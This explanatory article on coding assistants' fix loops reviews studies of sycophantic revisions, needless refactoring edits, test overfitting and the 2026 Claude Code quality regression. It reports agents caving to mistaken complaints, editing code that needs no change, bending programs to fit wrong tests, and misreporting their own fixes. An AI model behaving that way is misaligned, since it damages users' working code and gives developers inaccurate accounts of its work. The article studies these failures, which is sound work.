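In some of these cases, the assistant needs a fact that the current code doesn't contain. One regression that no tool in Ho and colleagues' comparison could fix involved schedules that wrap around, such as "from second 20 to second 10". To fix the handling of years, a developer had added a strict check to five fields, including seconds and minutes. The correct repair removed the check from four fields and kept it for the year. Only the earlier change shows why the year is different.

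Ho and colleagues then gave the models the change that had introduced each bug. GPT-4o repaired 39 of the 200 bugs, 1.6 times as many as the best method without this information. The code of the change and the developer's description of it both helped, but the code helped more. A developer facing a regression can therefore search the project's history for the change that broke the feature and paste it into the request. An agent with access to the history can do the search itself.

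Running the tests repeatedly is a poorer source of information. When GPT-4o could revise its patches for 150 Java bugs after seeing test results, the number that passed the tests rose from 35 to 60, but the number that were correct rose only from 13 to 18. Ho and colleagues suggest that the repeated feedback led the model to fit its patches to the tests.

Wang and colleagues gathered evidence from the running program instead. Their system, Kumushi, takes the input that caused a crash and generates variants that also crash the program, for up to 12 hours. It records every function that runs before each crash, ranks them by how strongly the evidence connects them to the fault, and gives the agent the top 20 before patching begins. On 178 bugs, 85% of Kumushi's patches stopped the crash and passed the tests, compared with 72% for PatchAgent.

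Codex did about as well as Kumushi on those automatic checks, but human experts who didn't know which system had written which patch preferred Kumushi's more often. On the 144 bugs where both had a passing patch, they chose Kumushi's 68 times and Codex's 39 times, and called 37 equal. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.0065). The experts also judged that Kumushi fixed the root cause more often. Since Kumushi adds runtime evidence, source code analysis and a ranking all at once, the result doesn't show how much the runtime evidence contributes by itself.

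The method needs a crash, and most wrong prices don't cause one. But a developer can do something similar by hand by reporting several failing inputs at once, with the source of each. For example, the report "1,299 from the American catalogue should be 1299, and 1,459 from the petrol station should be 1.459" rules out every fix that looks only at the string. If the developer reports the two inputs separately, the assistant is more likely to add a branch for each.

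Telling strong models to plan first seems to help little. When Orlanski and colleagues made agents write a plan before any code, the share of stages with all tests passed fell by between 1.0 and 6.6 points. In Fan and colleagues' harness, the planning tool nearly doubled the smallest model's success rate, from 13.6% to 25.2%, but slightly lowered the rates of the other three. However, the tool produces a task list rather than a diagnosis, and its own sample entry, "Fix the parser in foo.py", already assumes where the fault is.

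A diagnosis identifies where a value first became wrong and how to check that. None of these studies separately tested requiring one, so the case for it rests on the kinds of failure they found. PatchAgent drifted away from lines it had correctly examined, and a written diagnosis would at least let a developer notice that the edit is somewhere else. For the price parser, the diagnosis might read: "The string is correct when it leaves the supplier's file, and the price is wrong when `parse_price` returns it. Nothing in between records the number format." After writing this, an assistant has a reason to open the file that imports the supplier's list before it adds another branch.

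## The view that the assistant edits because the user insists

In the price parser example, the user always quoted the price that came out wrong, but many users write only "it's still broken". The assistant could then ask for a failing input, investigate further, or say that it doesn't know the cause. On this view, it edits again instead because its training has favoured answers that please people, and another patch looks more helpful than admitting ignorance.

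### Why approval could favour an edit

Companies train assistants partly by having people rate or compare answers, then making the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. A rater who doesn't run the code will probably prefer a new patch with a confident explanation to the answer "I do not know the cause", even if the patch fixes nothing. A model trained on many such choices could learn to respond to any complaint with an edit.

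Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively sycophantic. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. So training on user approval can make a model more sycophantic, at least in chat.

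*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) suggests a different cause for coding agents' needless edits. Most of the tasks used in the agents' reinforcement learning require a code change, so an agent that leaves the code alone seldom earns a reward. If this is the main cause, agents should make needless edits in response to a first, neutral bug report. If the main cause is seeking the user's approval, the user's insistence should lead to edits that the first report did not.

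### Valid and mistaken complaints

An assistant isn't caving in when it accepts a user's correct report that the code is still broken. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes an agent that added code to set up database tables and announced that the tables would now exist before other parts of the program accessed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent had good reason to go back to the code, but it learned from the complaint only that the last fix had failed. An agent that edits again immediately is guessing. It first needs new evidence, such as the input that fails, the expected result or a log, which it can often collect itself if it can run the program.

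The user can also be wrong. The fix may work while the shop is still showing yesterday's prices, or the user may have misread the specification. A test can be wrong too. An assistant that changes correct code just because the user objects is caving in, so it should check the complaint first and, if it finds nothing wrong, keep the code and explain why.

All three reports about the price parser were valid, so giving in to the user can't explain those branches. Eagerness to supply an edit might still explain why the assistant never asked where the prices came from.

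Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, has names for both errors. In a false reversal, mistaken criticism leads the agent to break a requirement that its work had met. In a missed correction, valid feedback leaves the fault in place. Bui combines the two in one score:

balanced accuracy = ((1 − false reversal rate) + successful correction rate) / 2

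An agent that ignores every complaint scores 0.5, because it never breaks or fixes anything. Obeying every complaint also gives a score of 0.5 if the agent fixes everything that was broken and breaks everything that worked. To score above 0.5, an agent has to tell valid complaints from mistaken ones.

### Ten requests to refactor

The largest test of insistence alone concerns refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (October 2026), Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues tested coding agents on 60 small Java codebases that were already clean. Fifty were standard algorithms in single files of 13 to 229 lines, and ten were highly graded student projects. The agents were Codex, running GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5, and Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

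A language model played the developer. It asked for further refactoring ten times in the same session and was instructed not to specify what to change, where, how or why. Testing five models on 60 codebases this way produced 3,000 turns.

Most of the improvement in quality came in the first turn. Complexity and warnings about poor design fell sharply and then levelled off, while the classes became steadily more dependent on one another. One round of tidying was therefore reasonable, but every model kept editing after it. Only 454 of the 3,000 turns, about 15%, left the code unchanged. The table gives averages for the 50 algorithms:

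| Model | Lines changed before the first stop, relative to the original program | Edited despite saying no edit was needed | Classes and methods added, then removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.2 times | 36.0% | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.4 times | 24.3% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.5 times | 4.0% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20.5 times | 4.0% | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.0 times | 16.0% | 13.0 |

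The first column counts the lines that the agent inserted, deleted or altered before the first turn in which it changed nothing. It doesn't mean that GPT-5.4's programs became 31 times as long. GPT-5.4 never stopped before the tenth turn, so its figure amounts to changing roughly three times the original number of lines per turn. In the student projects, which were much longer, the totals ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 times the original number of lines.

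The middle column shows how often the agent edited the code in turns where it said the code needed no further change. For Opus 4.8 the share reached 71.7% on the student projects. However, Jiang and colleagues detected these statements by searching for key phrases. Their accuracy figures imply that the search flagged about 167 turns in which the agent had edited the code, all of which count as contradictions. Some may be misreadings, since an agent can make one small change and say that any more would be pointless without contradicting itself.

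Another signal is the number of classes and methods that the agent deletes and later restores. This was rare. GPT-5.4 mini had the highest average, at 1.32 per program, and both Claude models averaged 0.02.

Opus 4.8 stopped earliest, at turn 3.2 on average, but then resumed editing, and its further changes totalled 6.7 times the program's original line count. It had more turns left after stopping than the GPT models, most of which stopped near the end or not at all. By a rough calculation, it changed about one program's worth of lines per turn after its first stop, down from three before. Across all models, agents left the code alone in 454 turns and asked for a concrete goal in 275 of them, which is a useful response to a vague request.

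Jiang and colleagues found that more reasoning didn't solve the problem, though they tested this on only one program. They ran GPT-5.5 on a binary search program ten times at each of five effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts. The model made substantial edits at every setting, and at higher ones it removed and rebuilt more of its own work. The pattern also persisted in large open-source projects and with a simulated expert who gave concrete directions, although an agent that follows concrete directions isn't really being too compliant.

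These results are about refactoring, so applying them to bug fixing requires an inference. Refactoring has no natural stopping point, and a user who asks for more of it is asking for an edit, whereas a bug fix is finished when the program behaves correctly. Jiang and colleagues also designed their simulated user to be demanding, and they didn't check whether the code still worked after the edits. Their results show that agents seldom resist a repeated request, but not that telling an agent the code is "still broken" leads to bad fixes.

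### Bug reports with nothing left to fix

Gloaguen and colleagues tested what agents do when no user insists on an edit. They took 200 issues from SWE-Bench Verified, applied the developers' fix to each, and gave agents the now outdated bug report. Depending on the model, agents made needless changes in 35% to 65% of cases, not counting edits to tests and documentation. *Confident and Wrong* had found similar behaviour on a much smaller set of tasks.

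The wording of the request made a large difference. The table shows how often two of the models correctly left the code alone:

| Instruction | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to resolve the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then address it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it or leave the code alone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

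Telling the agent to reproduce the bug had no effect unless the instruction also said that leaving the code alone was acceptable. In some runs, the agent noticed that the bug was gone and edited the code anyway. For GPT-5.4 mini, more reasoning effort again had no significant effect. These results fit the idea that agents have learned to treat every task as requiring a change. They also mean that many needless edits would happen even if the user didn't insist.

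But agents don't edit every time. In 150 further tasks, the code already contained a wrong patch by a weaker model, so the bug report was still valid. Sonnet 4.6 left the faulty code alone in 70.7% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. When the instruction allowed them to make no change, the figures rose to 81.3% and 93.6%. Agents apparently mistake a plausible failed fix for a finished one. A user who then says "still broken" is telling the agent something it missed, and a failing input would make the report harder to dismiss.

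### Pushback on patches that work

Bui comes closer to the question by having users criticise correct work. In one set of tests, Gemini models reviewed a patch and then received a single challenge. The table shows how often mistaken criticism caused a false reversal on tasks from two software benchmarks:

| Model | SWE-Together | SWE-Interact |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28.4% | 8.6% |
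| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.6% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 13.2% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.7% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 4.0 Argon | 8.9% | 10.4% |

The models usually resisted pressure from the user, but they gave in often enough to matter to a developer who complains several times a day. Newer models did better on SWE-Together, but there was no clear trend on SWE-Interact.

Bui then had the agent write a private checklist of its main claims about its work, the evidence for each, and its confidence, before it read the user's reply. If the complaint was vague and the agent was confident in the relevant claim, it was told to keep the code and ask which case had failed. If the complaint was specific, it was told to check that case before changing anything. False reversals fell to 0.23% in one of the ten comparisons and to zero in the others.

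The agent got very little of this gain when it wrote the same checklist after reading the complaint. It had the same evidence about its work in both conditions, so the complaint must have changed how it judged that evidence. This result is the best support for the view that insistence matters. Telling the agent to be stubborn reduced false reversals only by making it reject valid hints too.

In another experiment on 110 programming tasks, the agent submitted its own patch and then received a complaint about one requirement. The checklist again reduced false reversals after mistaken complaints, this time for all four Flash models, and more of the final patches passed. Bui works at Google and tested only Google's models, so other companies' agents may respond differently. The false reversal rate also covers only the disputed requirement, not damage elsewhere in the program. No published experiment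 appears to challenge only correct bug fixes and count every new bug that follows.

Agents seem to differ widely. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) put agents in small projects where the user insisted on something that the project's own documentation contradicted. Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash went along without mentioning the contradiction in all six of their replies, while Claude Code, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never did. Six replies are few, and they probably come from two scenarios run three times each, but a contrast this complete is unlikely to be due to chance.

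### Wrong tests

A failing test can put the same pressure on an assistant as an insistent user. In February 2026, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, gave six models 184 programming contest problems, each with a few visible tests. They swapped the expected outputs of two of those tests, which made both wrong. After each attempt the model saw one failing test, either sound or wrong, and wrote a new version of its program. Hidden tests, all of them sound, then measured how many programs were correct:

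| Model | First program | After one round of feedback | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4% | 71.4% | 78.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9% | 60.5% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.7% | 34.3% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, further trained on coding | 47.0% | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| R1-Distill 8B | 30.2% | 25.5% | 25.0% |
| R1-Distill 8B, further trained on coding | 40.3% | 37.9% | 35.3% |

All six models ended up worse than they began. GPT-5 changed its program to satisfy a wrong test and often changed it back when a correct test failed in the next round. Sonnet 4.5 mostly kept getting worse, although it improved from round to round when all the tests were correct.

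Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort the harmful changes into three main types. Its labels matched their own on 47 of 50 examples. For most models, the most common type made the program solve a different problem from the one in the specification, and accounted for 40% to 70% of the changes. In several models, another 30% to 43% altered the program's general logic to fit the wrong test. Hard-coding was relatively rare.

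Changes that bend a program's logic to fit a wrong test are also harder to spot than hard-coded special cases. In one puzzle about reordering a list of numbers, a wrong test expected "1 1" where the program had correctly printed "2 2". The model added a step that shifts every list so that its smallest number becomes 1, and described this in a comment as normalising the data. A hard-coded change to a program that identifies prime numbers was easier to see. A wrong test expected 0 to be prime, and the model added a branch for 0 with the comment "Special-case per feedback". Because of earlier feedback, the same program already treated 2 as not prime.

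The further-trained Qwen3 model was an exception. It hard-coded in 435 of its 855 harmful changes, compared with 73 of 229 before that training, which fits the earlier account of reinforcement learning on tests. When Chen and colleagues included wrong tests in the training, the number of harmful changes fell from 855 to 85, so models can learn to resist bad feedback.

The models in the experiment had to answer with a program and, unlike an assistant working with a developer, couldn't ask anyone whether the test was right. But they could have objected by submitting the same program again, and the problem statement gave them reason to.

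### When the user is wrong about the cause

A user can also be right that something is broken but wrong about why. Bo and colleagues studied this with 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student had 10 to 15 minutes to debug each of two programs that trained models to predict things such as who earns a high income. Each program contained four planted errors. For one program, the student had a chatbot instructed to agree with the user's ideas, and for the other, a chatbot without those instructions.

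Bo and colleagues scored the repairs on a scale where 0% means performing the same as the faulty program and 100% means performing the same as a fully repaired version. Students achieved 49.3% of the possible improvement on average with the less agreeable chatbot. They achieved 4.8% with the more agreeable one, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. The difference between the chatbots was significant (p = 0.003), although results varied greatly from student to student.

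Students asked the two chatbots a similar number of questions based on a mistaken idea, and they relied on both to a similar degree. When they relied on the agreeable chatbot, they were more often relying on bad advice. One student asked it about a cause unrelated to the actual errors, and it confirmed the idea and supplied code for it. The student then spent several turns trying to make that code run. In interviews afterwards, 17 of the 24 students described no difference between the chatbots related to agreeableness, and some blamed their own prompts for the poor results.

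The agreeable chatbot had instructions to agree, so the experiment measures the harm that agreement can do, not how often ordinary assistants agree. A separate model with access to the planted errors also gave both chatbots a note of the student's misconceptions, so the less agreeable one could correct mistakes that an ordinary assistant might have missed.

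## The view that a new version of the model or tool is to blame

Developers who complain about fix loops often add that the same assistant did better a month ago. They say their project and habits haven't changed, and conclude that the company must have changed the product. A product change can't explain why assistants add special cases at all, since models from several companies do it, but it could explain why one assistant starts doing it more often in a particular week.

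### What can change under a user

The model is the obvious thing to blame, because a company can replace it with one that has a worse habit, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tendency to add special cases. Edit-and-error loops have become rarer over the years, so new models generally help, but a model that is better on average can still be worse at one developer's kind of work.

A company can also change the default effort setting. *How LLM reasoning works* points out that effort affects tool calls as well as reasoning, so a model on low effort makes fewer tool calls. In the price parser example, it might patch the failing line without opening the file that imports the supplier's list.

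The harness's instructions, which most users never read, may also contribute. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), an unsigned blog post, quotes an instruction in Claude Code to produce "the simplest working solution". This could easily lead a model to add a special case. But an instruction can explain a sudden decline only if the company added or changed it shortly before.

The harness also determines what stays in the context. It can keep the edits but lose the reasons for them, as a poor summary after compaction can, and the model may then try a fix it had already rejected.

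Finally, companies run the same model on several kinds of hardware, and a fault in one kind can make the model produce wrong words or symbols. I expect this to cause scattered errors, such as broken syntax, more than a steady preference for special cases.

Changes outside the model can have large effects. In Fan and colleagues' tests, Mistral missed the right file far more often without its file tools.

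### The Claude Code complaint

In early April 2026, a user complained on Claude Code's GitHub page that Claude had become much worse at engineering work. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* linked the account to Stella Laurenzo, who holds that position. Fortune (2026) later reported that several heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions and some felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response.

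Laurenzo filed the complaint, but the data came from Ben Vanik, according to *Thinking Depth Regression*. He published the analysis under his GitHub name, benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. The analysis covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from January 30 to April 1, mostly from work on a compiler and related software. Claude wrote the text from Vanik's logs.

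| Measure | Jan 30 – Feb 12 | Feb 13 – Mar 7 | Mar 8 – Mar 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible changes of mind, such as "oh wait", per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The model also used the word "simplest" more often, up from 2.7 times per 1,000 tool calls in the first period to 4.7 in the last. In one two-hour stretch, it used the word six times while avoiding harder repairs, including one to a faulty code generator. This is close to special-casing, but none of the measures counts special cases or fix loops. Vanik found runs of three or more quick edits to the same file in every period. He says that in later periods the model no longer read the surrounding code between these edits, but he gives no counts.

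One of the most quoted figures is weaker evidence than it looks. Vanik wrote a script that catches phrases such as "good stopping point" and makes the model continue. It fired 173 times in the 17 days after March 8 and never before. But he wrote the script in response to this behaviour, so it may not have fired earlier only because it wasn't running yet.

The workload changed as well. In February, Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of the compiler. In early March, he ran five to ten or more across ten projects. The percentages in the table imply about 1,160 edits in the first period and 14,400 in the second. He counts only 1,498 requests to the model in all of February, so most of the 14,400 edits probably date from the first week of March, after he had scaled up. The comparison is therefore between a small amount of closely supervised work and a much larger amount of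 less supervised work.

### Whether hiding the reasoning reduced it

Claude Code stopped showing the model's reasoning to users between March 5 and March 12. Vanik's analysis links this to the decline because a separate quality complaint appeared on March 8, the day the share of hidden reasoning passed 50%.

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny on Hacker News) replied that this was "a UI-only change" and that the model reasoned as before. Anthropic's *Extended thinking models* supports his account, stating that reasoning is billed and passed back to the model the same way whether or not the user sees it.

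Vanik's own numbers support Cherny too. Each block of reasoning comes with a signature whose length closely tracks the length of the visible text (a correlation of 0.971), so Vanik could estimate the length even after the text disappeared. His estimate for the typical block was about 2,200 characters up to February 8, 720 in late February, 560 in the first days of March and 600 after March 12. Nearly all of the fall came before Claude Code hid anything. (The visible text is only a summary, so these figures may not reflect the full amount of reasoning.)

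Cherny offered two other explanations for the fall. On February 9, when Opus 4.6 launched, Claude Code switched to adaptive thinking, in which the model sets the length of its reasoning at each turn. On March 3, he said, it also lowered the default effort to medium. He recommended setting the effort back to high.

He then read five transcripts from a user who already had effort on high. He reported that the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, including a version number and a list of packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning. The transcripts show that high effort didn't guarantee any reasoning on a given turn. They can't show how often this happened, because there were only five and a dissatisfied user picked them out, and inventing a version number is not the same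 fault as special-casing.

Vanik rejected both explanations. In the Hacker News discussion, he wrote that his sessions reasoned far less than before, even with effort set to maximum and adaptive thinking switched off. He blamed a hidden, load-dependent limit on subscriptions. His figures by time of day do vary more after March 8, but several hours have few samples, and his estimates were lower overall for evenings and nights than for working hours.

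### Anthropic's three changes

On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirmed that the product had become worse for some users. The update named three causes, none of which was a change to the model's training.

The first was the default effort, which Anthropic lowered from high to medium on March 4 (Cherny had said March 3). At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests had shown medium effort to be slightly less capable but much faster. Claude Code showed a dialog about the change, and most users stayed on the new default. One user wrote on Hacker News that he noticed the change only when the output got worse, and that he lost perhaps a day to it. Anthropic restored the old default on April 7.

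The second was a bug that erased the model's reasoning. From March 26, Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it cleared it on every later turn too, keeping only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the model was in the middle of a task, the reasoning behind that task also disappeared. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits. Anthropic says this caused the forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices that users had reported. It fixed the bug on April 10.

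This is the clearest known case of a change to a tool producing something like a fix loop. It also complicates the view that failed attempts in the context cause the harm. The edits stayed, and the model repeated itself because it had lost the reasons for them. Li and colleagues' replays suggest the same for code, since scores fell after they removed the model's earlier replies.

The third was an instruction to be brief, which Anthropic added on April 16. It limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final answers unless a task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. When Anthropic later removed instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

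### Matching the dates

Vanik's weekly figures can be set beside these changes:

| Week starting | File reads per edit | Changes that week |
|---|---|---|
| January 26 | 21.8 | |
| February 2 | 6.3 | |
| February 9 | 5.2 | Opus 4.6 and adaptive thinking (February 9) |
| February 16 | 2.8 | |
| February 23 | 3.2 | |
| March 2 | 2.5 | Lower default effort (March 4); hiding of reasoning begins (March 5) |
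| March 9 | 2.2 | All reasoning hidden (March 12) |
| March 16 | 1.7 | |
| March 23 | 2.0 | Bug that erases reasoning (March 26) |
| March 30 | 1.6 | Logs end (April 1) |

The lower default effort could explain complaints from March 4 onward, including the one on March 8, and some of the rise in interruptions. It came too late to explain most of the fall in reads per edit. By the last full week of February, the ratio had already dropped to 3.2, about three-quarters of the way from 6.6 to 2.0. More effort may not prevent every kind of bad edit either, since more reasoning didn't stop agents from making needless changes in the experiments on refactoring and on bugs that were already fixed.

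The bug that erased reasoning could explain complaints about repetition between March 26 and April 10, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The bug overlaps with only the last week of Vanik's logs. Interruptions did rise from 5.9 to 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls after March 23, although reads per edit barely changed.

The brevity instruction was added two weeks after the logs end, so it can't have caused anything in them. It could have contributed to complaints between April 16 and 20, but Opus 4.7 came out on the same day as the instruction, so many users got both at once.

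None of the three explains what happened in February. Adaptive thinking was introduced at the right time, and Cherny's transcripts make it a plausible cause, but Anthropic's April account doesn't mention it. Opus 4.6 came out on the same date, so the early "good" sessions probably ran mostly on an older model, and the difference in the logs may partly be a difference between two models. The February ratios are based on little work, and the largest fall in the table, from 21.8 to 6.3, came before any of the known changes. I think something probably changed in February, but we can't tell from the logs whether it was the reasoning, the model or Vanik's tasks.

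Anthropic also doesn't confirm that special-casing increased or say how many users each change affected. The 3% drop is the only measured loss it gives. It denies ever degrading its models intentionally and says that its API, the service through which other programs use Claude, was not affected. But in the Hacker News discussion, one user reported the same decline through GitHub's Copilot, and another had seen it in a different harness that had hardly changed since December. These are only anecdotes, but if those two users are right, Claude Code's settings can't explain every complaint. Other users thought that people's expectations had risen.

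A consultancy's technology chief, quoted by LeadDev, pointed out that the explanation came about seven weeks after the first change. Anthropic says it began investigating reports in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from ordinary variation in feedback, and that its own tests didn't reproduce the problems.

### Earlier cases

People were already arguing about silent changes in 2023. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same programming problems. The share of answers that ran exactly as submitted fell from 52% to 10%. Much of the drop was due to formatting, because the June version tended to put markup around its code and the test tried to run the markup too. A program that pasted the answers straight into a file would have broken, but the result didn't mean that the model had become that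 much worse at programming.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces complaints from August and early September 2025 to three overlapping bugs in the hardware and software that ran its models. The first bug sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer contexts. It affected 0.8% of requests initially and 16% in the worst hour, and about 30% of the Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message go to the wrong server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so a user who replied "it's still broken" would often have got another answer from the wrong server.

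The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third could make the system drop the most likely next word. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers had noticed that word going missing in one particular setting and added a workaround, much as coding assistants add special cases. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper fault it had been hiding.

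OpenAI had less success finding a cause when complaints about Codex increased around the launch of GPT-5-Codex on September 15, 2025. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that a team investigated full-time for a week and found no single large problem. Older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it. A bug that made answers switch language mid-sentence affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Changes to the instructions over the previous two months had done no harm.

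Two of the findings are relevant to fix loops. When Codex failed to apply an edit, it sometimes deleted the file and wrote it again, which could cause damage if something interrupted it. Evaluations also confirmed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. This is evidence from coding that repeated summaries reduce performance, although OpenAI gives no figures. Over the same period, a growing share of sessions used compaction, and users connected more external tools. The average session could therefore get worse even if sessions of the same length and setup gave the same results as before.

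In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, johnzfitch (2026) claims that a security change in the October 1, 2025 release caused a fault that OpenAI's team overlooked in the inquiry, and that he reported it in January 2026 with a way to reproduce it. But that release came too late to explain the complaints from September.

A later case shows how little a single comparison can establish. In the forum thread *Codex has recently started ignoring instructions and making unsafe patches*, a user found GPT-5.4 suddenly hard to control, switched to GPT-5.5, and reported that everything was back to normal. But the user was now also following a strict routine of making one change at a time and approving each patch first. Either the new model or the routine could have helped. People also tend to switch after an unusually bad few days, so the next few days would probably have been better anyway.

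### Why one user can hardly tell

An assistant that fixes 70% of bugs will sometimes, by chance, fail on most of the bugs a developer gives it in a week. If 100,000 developers each ask it for ten fixes in a week, about 4,700 of them will see six or more failures, even though its success rate hasn't changed. Some of them will have updated the tool that week, and they will understandably blame the update.

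Suppose the update did some harm, and the success rate fell from 70% to 67%. (Anthropic doesn't say what score its 3% drop started from, or whether it means percentage points.) A standard formula gives the approximate number of independent runs needed on each version to detect such a fall:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, which statisticians call 80% power. With 0.70 and 0.67, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4311 / 0.0009, or about 3,750 runs. At ten fixes per working day, a developer would need a year and a half on each version. Larger falls are much easier to detect:

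| Success rate falls from 70% to | Runs needed on each version |
|---|---|
| 67% | about 3,750 |
| 60% | about 350 |
| 50% | about 90 |
| 35% | about 30 |

Everyday use needs even more runs than this, because fixes in the same session aren't independent. If the assistant has misunderstood the project, it may fail five times for the same reason. The bugs also change from week to week, and they may get harder as the project grows.

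Logs like Vanik's partly avoid the problem, because each session contains many reads and edits but only a few finished fixes. A rise in unread edits from 6.2% to 33.7%, over thousands of edits, is very unlikely to be chance. A change in an agent's behaviour can therefore be visible in logs long before it is visible in the success rate. But if the developer's projects changed at the same time, the logs aren't enough to identify the cause.

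### A fair check

To find out whether an update is to blame, a developer has to run both versions on the same bugs and keep everything else the same, including the effort setting, the wording of the request, and whichever of the model or harness is not being tested. Each run should start fresh from the same copy of the code, and the developer should check the result with held-out tests. Alternating between the two versions, instead of running one on Monday and the other on Friday, keeps a busy server or a faulty machine from affecting only one of them.

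"Last week's version" is too vague to identify a release. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists Claude Code 2.1.113 on April 17 and 2.1.114 on April 18, in the middle of the episode with the brevity instruction. It also gives the command that displays the installed version, `claude --version`. By November, Anthropic was still changing the tool's built-in guidance, in one case to recommend certain typefaces, so an update can change the model's instructions even when it is unrelated to fixing bugs.

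A developer can reinstall an old harness and request a particular model, but can't choose the servers that run the model or undo a change the company has made on its side. If the old version now does as badly as the new one, the cause could be on the company's side, or the assistant may never have gotten worse. A developer can tell which only by comparing against results saved from before the update, so it's worth running the check once while the assistant still seems to be working well.

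Testing both versions on the same bugs also reduces the number of runs needed. Suppose the old version always fixes 60% of the bugs, never fixes 20%, and fixes the remaining 20% half the time. Its success rate is 70%, and only the last group varies from run to run. If the new version fixes bugs in that group only 35% of the time, the overall rate drops to 67%, and detecting the drop takes about 830 runs on each version instead of 3,750. The result applies only to those bugs, and 830 runs is still a job for a company or a research group. A single developer who runs ten bugs ten times on each version can expect to detect a drop of roughly 19 points, or a somewhat smaller one if most of the bugs give the same result every time.

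A developer who cares about one bad habit can check it with less work. For the price parser, the developer would give both versions the original function and the first bug report, ten times each, and count how many replies include a question about where the prices come from. If eight of the old version's replies do and only one of the new version's does, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). If both versions add a branch for "1,299.00" nearly every time, going back to the old one won't help.

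## Whether failed attempts cause more failures or hard bugs cause both

The more often an assistant has failed to fix a bug, the less likely its next attempt is to work. This could be because the failed attempts have confused the model, as developers often conclude, or because the bug is too hard for it, since hard bugs also accumulate failed attempts. If the failed attempts cause the later failures, clearing the conversation should help. If the bug is too hard, the assistant will probably fail in the new conversation too.

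### A success rate that falls by itself

Suppose, using invented figures, that a project has 50 easy bugs, which the assistant fixes in 80% of attempts, and 50 hard ones, which it fixes in 10%. Suppose also that earlier failures have no effect at all, so every attempt on a bug has the same chance as the first. On average, this happens:

| Attempt | Easy bugs left | Hard bugs left | Fixed on this attempt | Success rate |
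|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 45 | 45% |
| 2 | 10 | 45 | 12.5 | 23% |
| 3 | 2 | 40.5 | 5.7 | 13% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 36.5 | 4.0 | 11% |

The success rate falls from 45% on the first attempt to 13% on the third, although no bug has become harder. Most of the easy bugs have been fixed by the third attempt, so 95% of the remaining ones are hard.

The same thing happens with real bugs. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026), Ye, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini try to fix each of 75 bugs from Python projects six separate times. It succeeded in 268 of 449 attempts (60%). After each failure, they ran the model again on the original code with the same prompt, and it succeeded only 30% of the time. With the larger GPT-5.4, the success rate fell from 81% to 44%. The failed attempts can't have misled either model, because nothing from them remained in the code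 or the prompt.

### The Debugging Decay Index

The best-known measurement of declining success is the Debugging Decay Index. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, tested 18 models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Each model had one attempt at writing the function and up to five at debugging it. They then fitted a curve to the results:

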